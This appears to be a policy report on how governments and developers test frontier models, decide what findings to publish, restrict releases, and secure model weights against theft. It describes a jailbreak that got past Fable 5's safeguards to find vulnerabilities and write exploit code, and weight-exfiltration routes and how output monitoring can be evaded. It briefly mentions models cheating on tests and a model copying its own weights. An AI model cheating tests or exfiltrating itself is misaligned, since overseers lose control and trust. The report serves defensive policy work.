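| Fix the weakness | Protects every user of the model | Stricter filters also block harmless work | The developer; the EU AI Office can order it |
| Give defenders early access | They can patch their systems before attackers get the model | Organisations outside the group have to wait | The developer, in the US together with the government |
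| Narrow or delay the release | Buys time when no fix is ready | Customers lose a useful tool | The developer; the US Commerce Department has also used export controls |
| Tell the public | Buyers and defenders can protect themselves | Attackers can read the finding too | The institute, if its superiors and its agreements allow |
| Classify the finding | Keeps weapons knowledge and intelligence secret | Engineers without clearance can't use it | Government officials |

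The best choice depends on what the testers found. A developer can often fix a jailbreak within days, so the testers can report it privately and publish later. If the model is very good at hacking, the developer can't reduce that skill without also making the model worse at finding flaws for defenders, so early access or a slower release makes more sense. If an open-weight model is already online, officials can do little except warn people.

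Giving defenders early access requires deciding who counts as a defender. About 100 organisations had early access through the US government's process by August 2026, according to De Mooy, but officials had published no criteria for joining them. A hospital, for example, could not tell whether it qualified. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on the work an organisation does.

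### Repairs after a test

Two earlier cases show that private repair can work well. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic redesigned a safeguard after government testers got past it. Customers did not have to stop using a product in either case.

The repair of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much more disruptive. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

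Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the company says could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix may therefore have hindered programmers more than it hindered attackers, unless the technique would also have worked on harder flaws.

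### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic made that repair under pressure. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

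The government has not cited a test of its own as the basis for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the treasury secretary. The NSA's classified hacking test can't have played a part, because agencies had only just begun to design it, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

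Before Fable 5's release, testers from the US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But a narrow jailbreak can still be serious, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out conflicting accounts of how serious this one was. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, described a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

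Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. This is strong evidence that the code gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which got past the filter for easy flaws and might also work for flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Testers could find out by trying the technique on harder flaws. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but gave no results from such a test.

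Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. A better filter would not have met that concern. The government lifted the controls after more than two weeks, by which time Anthropic had installed a better filter, so the timing fits both explanations.

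The dispute lasted partly because the two sides had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Developers have an interest in low scores, so the scores would be more convincing if an institute assigned them.

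### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch its new GPT-5.6 models generally. At the government's request, it instead released them to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

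There is even less public evidence of testing behind this restriction than behind the order to Anthropic. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do, and Axios described the preview as an "additional testing period". But OpenAI attributed the restriction to the government's request and did not mention a jailbreak or a failed test. Officials may have had good reasons that they kept secret, but outsiders cannot judge them.

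OpenAI objected to making such previews the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Still, a preview does less damage than a recall. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they had started to build on. Officials who want time to examine a model should therefore ask for it before launch.

### The argument that this is licensing

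Critics say that the United States now licenses frontier models without a law that allows it. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but argues that the steps together do, because officials set the standard, choose who gets a model early, and have shown that they will punish a company that refuses. The Next Web reported that one AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

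According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the administration replies that the scheme is voluntary and balances American leadership in AI against the risk of cyberattacks. The disclaimer in Trump's June order supports this. On this view, the export controls were a last resort against one uncooperative company, and OpenAI agreed to its preview.

The reply is correct that a developer can decline a review under the order without breaking any rule. It is less convincing about what happened in practice, because for the largest American developers the review was voluntary in June only in a formal sense. Anthropic turned down a request and received a binding order. OpenAI knew this when it received a request two weeks later. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

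Many of the critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants it to have that power under a transparent statutory process. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The critics object to the lack of published standards and of any way to appeal, which makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, which made it easy to suspect a political motive. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, made much the same objection in a post quoted by CyberScoop, criticising "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

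De Mooy suggests rules to make the review more predictable. It would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review and perhaps a congressional override.

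### Legal limits on licensing and secrecy

A president can't create a general licensing system for AI models by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power to do so, and Just Security expects courts to block a system that lacks this authority. The Commerce Department therefore relied on export law, which lets it impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a private letter. It normally uses these "is informed" letters to stop sales to particular foreign buyers, such as Chinese chip firms. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the letter to Anthropic unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

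The letter became public on 16 June. In it, the department cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department did not explain how that rule could cover everyone else.

The central legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model receives an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to technology is not a release.

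The government has two counterarguments. First, users can train an imitation of a model on its answers, so access may eventually reveal some of the technology. Second, an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein finds the second argument arguable, but it fits a ban on certain answers better than a ban on the whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left less for a court to decide.

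Export law is also poorly suited to this purpose. It gave the department no direct power over American users, who lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling at home. If enforced literally, the order would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from helping to fix the flaw.

Any U.S. licensing law would have to respect the First Amendment. Courts are strictest with rules that single out speech for its content, so Congress could defend a requirement for security tests more easily than one about a model's political answers.

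Officials have more freedom, within limits, to keep their own test results secret. The classification order that President Obama signed in 2009 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It also forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, or basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The NSA can therefore classify its own hacking test, but it can't use that order to classify what a university or a developer discovers independently.

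### The halt to CAISI's reports

The White House halted CAISI's reports in early June, and the only official reason Hindustan Times gives is that agencies were still carrying out the executive order. That does not explain why the reports had to stop, since CAISI could have kept publishing while the NSA built a separate classified test. Security officials may have worried that the reports would reveal what the government was looking for, but the struggle over who would run the reviews is at least as likely an explanation.

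Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June supporting the NSA's new role but asking that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. He said its reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and given other researchers a basis for further work. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August for the specific justification.

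By then CAISI had started publishing again. On 17 July it released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, nine days after finishing it. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before the planned release of its weights. The halt interrupted CAISI's assessments for about six weeks.

Unlike the older reports, the July reports have no section on how often models agree with Communist Party talking points. In late 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the same company, agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A newspaper or a school choosing a model could use those figures. The White House had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to do this research and publish it "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether the tests would continue.

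Both July reports assess Chinese models, and CAISI included American ones only for comparison. In the Fable 5 dispute, CAISI had tested the safeguards in question, and a short public summary could have helped settle whose account was right. Instead, the public learned CAISI's opinion from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it.

AISI has been more open about American models. It published its Mythos findings within days and has named models that cheated in its tests. It usually describes its methods too, but withholds its most dangerous test questions and sometimes the developers' names. Its record shows that an institute can publish useful results on hacking without giving instructions for it, but not how much AISI has held back to keep developers cooperative.

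### Deciding what to publish

An institute could ask whether publishing each finding would help defenders, buyers and other evaluators more than it would help attackers. The answer often differs between parts of the same test.

| Finding | Who could use it | Value to attackers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, with attempts, limits and baseline | Buyers, defenders, evaluators | Small | Publish |
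| Political bias or censorship | Buyers | Almost none | Publish |
| The fact, length and outcome of a review | Customers, legislators | Almost none | Publish |
| A working jailbreak | The developer | High until the developer fixes it | Report privately; describe it after the fix |
| An unpatched flaw in other software | The software's maker | High until users install the patch | Report privately; publish later |
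| Weapons questions with correct answers | Cleared evaluators | High for years | Withhold; share with cleared allies |

The third row is based on De Mooy's argument that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. She also proposes yearly statistics on how many models the government has reviewed. A company might reasonably want to keep a review secret before it announces a product, so the institute could wait until the release to disclose the review.

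Deciding whether to publish is harder when the finding is that a model has weak safeguards. When CAISI reported the gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking, it also told criminals which model to download. But publication helps a bank's security team more, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and find the gaps in an afternoon, while the team may not have thought to check. If a closed model has the same weakness, the institute should wait to publish until the developer has fixed it, because attackers might not find it on their own.

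Detailed results can also reassure people. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage of an attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best models reached it for about 20. Defenders can use this result to decide how urgently to act, and it doesn't reveal how to improve the attacks.

The government could have handled the Fable 5 jailbreak in the same way, by keeping the prompt secret and publishing the number of flaws, their severity and whether older models could also find them. Anthropic released much of this information within three weeks. If officials had published it on 12 June, customers would have known why they had lost the model, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same weakness.

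## How developers protect model weights

A developer can repair, restrict or withdraw a model only while it controls the weights. Someone who copies them can run the model on other machines, train it not to refuse requests and keep it indefinitely. A stolen login to the developer's service gives an intruder less control, because the developer can still read the prompts, filter the answers and cancel the login.

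In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They could access several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights, because they could then have run the model on other computers.

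Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on which most later work relies, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

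RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can remember it. The weights can take up a terabyte, which is far too much to memorise, and most people who use a model never need to read the file.

### Routes of loss

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers had already used most of them against other kinds of target.

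The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. An employee with legitimate access might copy the weights for money, out of resentment or under threat. An outsider who steals that employee's password can do the same while appearing to be the employee, so measures against insiders also stop many hackers.

Suppliers give attackers more ways to reach model weights. Developers use outside software, hire contractors and buy equipment, and an attacker can compromise any of these before they reach the developer. Many models also run in data centres owned by cloud companies, whose staff have access to the machines. With physical access, an attacker can use a $180 USB cable to gain full remote control of a device. Weights can also leak through outside researchers with approved access, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

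In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a model that copies its own weights as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat, but have not yet written any specifically for it.

A developer has to defend all of these routes, because securing one does not make up for neglecting another. Guarding and encrypting the main copy of the weights does little good if someone has left a backup on an ordinary server.

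### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, then defined a security level to stop each group. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls; multifactor login; commercial security products | Not specified |
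| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of copies; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Central storage; software that limits copying; approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | 4 |
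| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The main change between SL3 and SL4 is that the developer builds its essential limits into hardware instead of trusting software to enforce them. At SL3, well-reviewed software can enforce the ban on copying the weights, but state hackers may know of flaws in that software that nobody else has found. SL4 covers operations that the leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, so a well-known AI company is a realistic target.

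Attacks at the SL5 level are rarer and much stronger. Thiergart and colleagues describe them as equivalent to the work of 1,000 experts over years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL1 and SL2 therefore work better as a checklist than the higher levels do.

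The scale also reflects what attackers could do in 2024. AI agents have since taken over AISI's most heavily defended test network, so a criminal group with a similar agent may carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states. A company that reached SL3 in 2024 and has not improved its security since may no longer be safe from criminals.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the most detailed recent work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project inside an American nonprofit. It began in March 2025 and has consulted people including the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its standard, which focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5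 within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national programme with the same goal.

### The main controls and their costs

The simplest control is to let fewer people access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The limit would be hardest on researchers who study a model's internal workings. Developers can reduce this problem with tools that let researchers run approved experiments without being able to copy the weights.

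Anthropic planned several controls to protect its model weights in October 2024, according to its safety policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Staff who needed the weights would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware key and obtaining a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which describes the industry's own baseline, similarly recommends that at least two administrators cooperate on any task critical to security. Requiring a second person causes delays, for example when an engineer fixing a fault at night has to wake someone up.

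Central storage reduces the number of places to guard, but a large service runs from several data centres, and each needs a copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", closed groups of machines, each at a single site. Any large transfer between enclaves would travel on an encrypted drive. They concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, because the sites have to exchange so much data. One speculative workaround is to exchange training updates by drive once a day.

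The draft's design places the enclaves inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers work on the larger network, and their code must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it can run next to the weights. A public chatbot could not operate this way, so the design suits models that a company uses for its own research.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose to isolation, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security.

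Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. *Confidential computing* hardware keeps them readable only inside a protected area. It relies on *attestation*, checkable evidence of which hardware, software and weights a machine is using. Typically, the chip proves its identity with a secret key installed at the factory and reports what software it has loaded. If the report matches an approved list, the owner of the weights sends the decryption key. The chip then decrypts the weights internally and encrypts its results before the rest of the computer can read them, so a cloud employee who controlled the server would see only scrambled data.

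RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technology in 2024, although it was not yet ready for production. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial suppliers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Chips take years to design, so developers that want better protection by 2029 have to press manufacturers for it now.

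Developers can test whether these controls work together by having outsiders attack them. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded external team with access to the designs and code. At SL4, staff and automated tools also try to extract the weights. Such tests are expensive, and the testers learn where the defences are weak, so the developer has to protect their findings almost as carefully as the weights.

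### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even if the developer does not know how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Weight files are very large and chatbot answers are small, so a limit should hinder thieves more than customers.

Here is an illustrative example. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

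| Rate of outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 4 megabytes of text per second (32 megabits) | 2.9 days |

At the fastest rate, a thief could copy the weights overnight. Limiting outgoing data to 10 megabits per second would give the security team more than a week to notice. But a busy service might have to send 4 megabytes of text per second, enough for 10,000 people at 400 characters per second each, which is more than three times the limit. At that rate, the service would send as much data as the whole model every 2.9 days. If a thief can disguise the weights as answers, the limit would not protect them for long.

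Compression can help both the operator and the thief. If the operator could compress its answers to a tenth of their size, it could lower the limit to 3.2 megabits per second, and the theft would take 29 days. Thieves can also compress the weights (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), and halving the file size would halve the time. Text is usually easier to compress than weights, which favours the operator.

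The limit also has to apply to the data centre as a whole, because a thief who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the file from each without making any single server look unusual.

Developers therefore need to check what their services send as well as how much. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model chooses its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can use the same seed to check whether the model would have produced a given answer. Tiny differences in how computers do arithmetic cause some mismatches even when no one is stealing data, and a careful thief can hide data only among those. Checking takes fairly little compute because the server can process a finished answer all at once, which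 is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of normal, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a 1-terabyte model whose service sends about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the illustrative example, the thief could hide 20 kilobytes per second, 0.5% of the normal 4 megabytes per second, and the theft would take about 19 months. The 19-month figure is optimistic because the example model is more than 30 times larger than any they tested. The method also fails if the thief controls the checking server or physically removes a drive.

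RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were very useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends on the machine. A limit by itself does little to protect a busy public service, but it could be very effective for a research computer that seldom needs to send anything out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

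Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's 2023 promise to strengthen its safeguards, including those against theft of model weights, if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. The resulting standard, ASL-3, covers non-state attackers and includes two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding "sophisticated insiders", people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, so Anthropic promises less than SL3 on this point, but it goes further on others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data also resemble SL4, although the network enforces them instead of the hardware.

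Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to a third-party summary titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reason was that a single company might be unable to reach the higher levels.

Anthropic described its current defences in a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, lists ten controls, including hardware keys, separate network zones, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The defences are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not states that use a series of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such an attack. The company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which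 six, so readers can't tell how complete any one control is.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) set two further security goals. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It does not guarantee that its protections will work against future attackers.

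OpenAI's most relevant promise, in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, is to apply safeguards during development to any model that reaches the "Critical" level of ability, whether or not it plans to release the model. This matters because someone could steal the weights before release. The timing of safeguards became a practical question with Astra in August 2026.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Its measures include encrypted weights, multifactor login and approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. RAND places all three measures at SL3 or below. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August.

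Some of these promises are now connected to the law. The framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, describes how the company protects model weights, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Its broader safety policy is still voluntary.

Outside estimates are close to what the companies describe. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3 and suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research. Neither estimate is an audit, but Anthropic's admission about state attackers is strong evidence that at least one leading developer is below SL5.

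SL5 may also arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without people. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens and the SL5 timetable holds, such a model would exist at least a year before the defences designed for it.

### Known breaches

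Two developers are known to have lost control of model weights early on. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. According to RAND, at least one of these models, and arguably both, ranked among the most capable of their time.

The reported incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed things other than model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 a settings mistake in Anthropic's publishing system revealed Mythos Preview before the company planned to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview in April took no weights.

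Anthropic's three incidents involved configuration errors, accidental disclosure and a supplier's staff, so basic precautions still matter even at a company working on isolated networks. These incidents are much weaker evidence about foreign states, because advanced hacking groups often stay hidden for years, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most attacks by the best-resourced states. Such a group could have copied a model without anyone outside the group knowing.

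### Whether stricter security is worth the cost

Strict security slows research because engineers have to wait for approvals, move data on physical drives and work without ordinary online tools. This lets competitors with looser rules get ahead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports stronger protection but warns that companies will ignore proposals that do not address these drawbacks. Critics can also argue that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability, so stolen weights would provide capabilities that will soon be freely available.

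Those months are still valuable because defenders use them to repair their systems. A theft may also go unnoticed. Institutes can test an open model and warn the public within weeks of its release, but they can't warn anyone about a stolen copy they don't know exists.

The gap between closed and open models is also measured between publicly available models. Developers keep other models for internal work, including versions without safeguards and versions trained, for research, to be as dangerous as possible. These may be well ahead of anything an open developer is about to release. If a stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to build a better one, so the thief's advantage could last long after open models catch up with the original.

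The open-weight argument suggests a realistic target for the defences, which is to make copying a model take longer than open developers need to match it. The thief would then end up with something no better than a free download. AISI estimates that open developers need four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, and Rinberg and colleagues think their method could stretch a theft beyond 200 days. Making online theft very slow may be enough for a model that open developers will soon match. The developer would still need guards and strict access rules, because an insider with a drive can take the whole file at once.

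Developers can also limit the burden of security by reserving the strictest rules for the most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a minimum of roughly SL4 protection for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. Researchers could then handle less dangerous models under ordinary rules. The company would first need a complete list of its internal models and a quick way to assess the risk of each, because a variant it never plans to release might otherwise go untested.

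## What governments do to secure AI computing

Governments have some defences against state hackers that companies lack. Their intelligence agencies know how such hackers work, their officials can check staff against classified records, and their trade departments decide who may buy advanced chips. AI safety institutes take part in this work but lead little of it.

| Task | Who leads in Britain | AISI's part | Who leads in the US | CAISI's part |
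|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Science ministry, AISI and the NCSC | Joint lead | Defence, energy and intelligence bodies | Absent |
| Set standards | Science ministry and the NCSC | Advises developers on best practice | NIST | Joint lead on data centres |
| Share threat intelligence and test defences | NCSC | Advises on AI agents | NSA and CISA | Advises on AI agents |
| Control access to chips | Trade officials | Absent | Bureau of Industry and Security | Supplies evidence on foreign models |

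The division of work mostly follows expertise. A cyber agency knows how foreign spies get into a building or a network, while an AI safety institute knows how engineers use model weights and what an AI agent might try from the inside.

### Britain's research programme

On 29 January 2026 the UK's science ministry, AISI and the NCSC announced a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure, the computing systems developers use to build and run advanced models. The programme began with a call for information. The government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists four dangers: theft of models, exposure of the data they process, tampering or disruption, and harm from autonomous agents running on the system.

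Officials wanted to know which protections a company could add to an existing data centre and which it would have to build in from the start. They also asked who would buy stronger security. That may be the harder question, because developers have too little reason to pay for the best protection. Much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on other people.

The programme may cover eight research areas:

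| Research area | What it means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain separation | A guarded crossing between networks with different levels of trust | Keeping up with the amount of data AI uses |
| Trusted computing | Evidence that machines run only approved hardware and software | Collecting it from a whole cluster of machines |
| Protection against copying | Encrypted weights that only approved machines can unlock | Chips must decrypt the weights to use them |
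| Verifiable confidential computing | Hardware protection for data in use that outsiders can check | Clues such as timing can still reveal secrets |
| Advanced cryptography | Calculating with data that stays encrypted | It is usually much slower |
| Monitoring of internal links | Watching the fast connections between chips, servers and storage | The links carry too much data to inspect closely |
| System-wide records | Logs that help staff notice and investigate a break-in | Deciding what to collect |
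| Defence against revealing answers | Stopping users from learning a model's secrets through queries | Hostile queries can look normal |

Defence organisations already use *cross-domain* systems to pass information between secret and ordinary networks. A guard device between the two checks each item and lets through only certain kinds of data. In an AI data centre, the model's weights would stay on the inner network. The guard would let questions in and answers out as plain text of limited length, but would block a file of weights. It would not catch weights hidden in ordinary answers, so the operator would still need to limit and check outputs.

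Attestation begins with a small piece of code that attackers cannot easily change, usually inside a chip. It calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the next program before starting it, and that program does the same for the one after. The chip then sends the list of fingerprints for checking. Changing one weight in a trillion would give the model a different fingerprint. The British programme calls for this evidence for the hardware, its built-in software, ordinary software, the weights and the components of AI agents. Attestation can show that a machine is running the approved model, but not that the model is safe.

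Protection against copying model weights builds on attestation. Film studios encrypt films and give the keys only to approved players, and a developer could similarly encrypt weights and give the keys only to approved servers. Pirates often break the studios' protection because they have the player at home and can take it apart. A dishonest data centre operator would have the same physical access to the servers.

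The company OPAQUE has published an open standard of this kind, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. The demonstration therefore tested the rules for releasing a key, but a buyer can learn little from it about whether the hardware would enforce them.

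Organisations had until 28 February to reply to the call, in no more than five pages and without classified information. Officials said they might publish a summary and would use the replies to plan pilots in a controlled environment. In May, the UK government page for the call still had no summary or news of a pilot. The science ministry had collected the replies, so the July reorganisation may have slowed the programme.

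The call offered no funding, and ministers reserved none of AISI's extra £120 million for secure computing. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £130 million for cyber defence. Of this, £60 million will pay for defensive AI agents and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Data centres may benefit from both, but neither replaces research on protecting model weights.

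### Memorandum 11 and the security agencies

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after his order on reviewing models. Most of the memorandum concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but one paragraph deals with the security of private developers. In it, Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, working through the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

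The agencies may offer companies:

- intelligence about threats, and joint red-teaming exercises;
- help with vetting employees;
- research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

Vetting may be the most valuable of these, since insiders are a serious risk and a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Trump also wanted the partnerships to address distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Better physical security at a data centre does not prevent this, because the attacker uses the service like any other customer.

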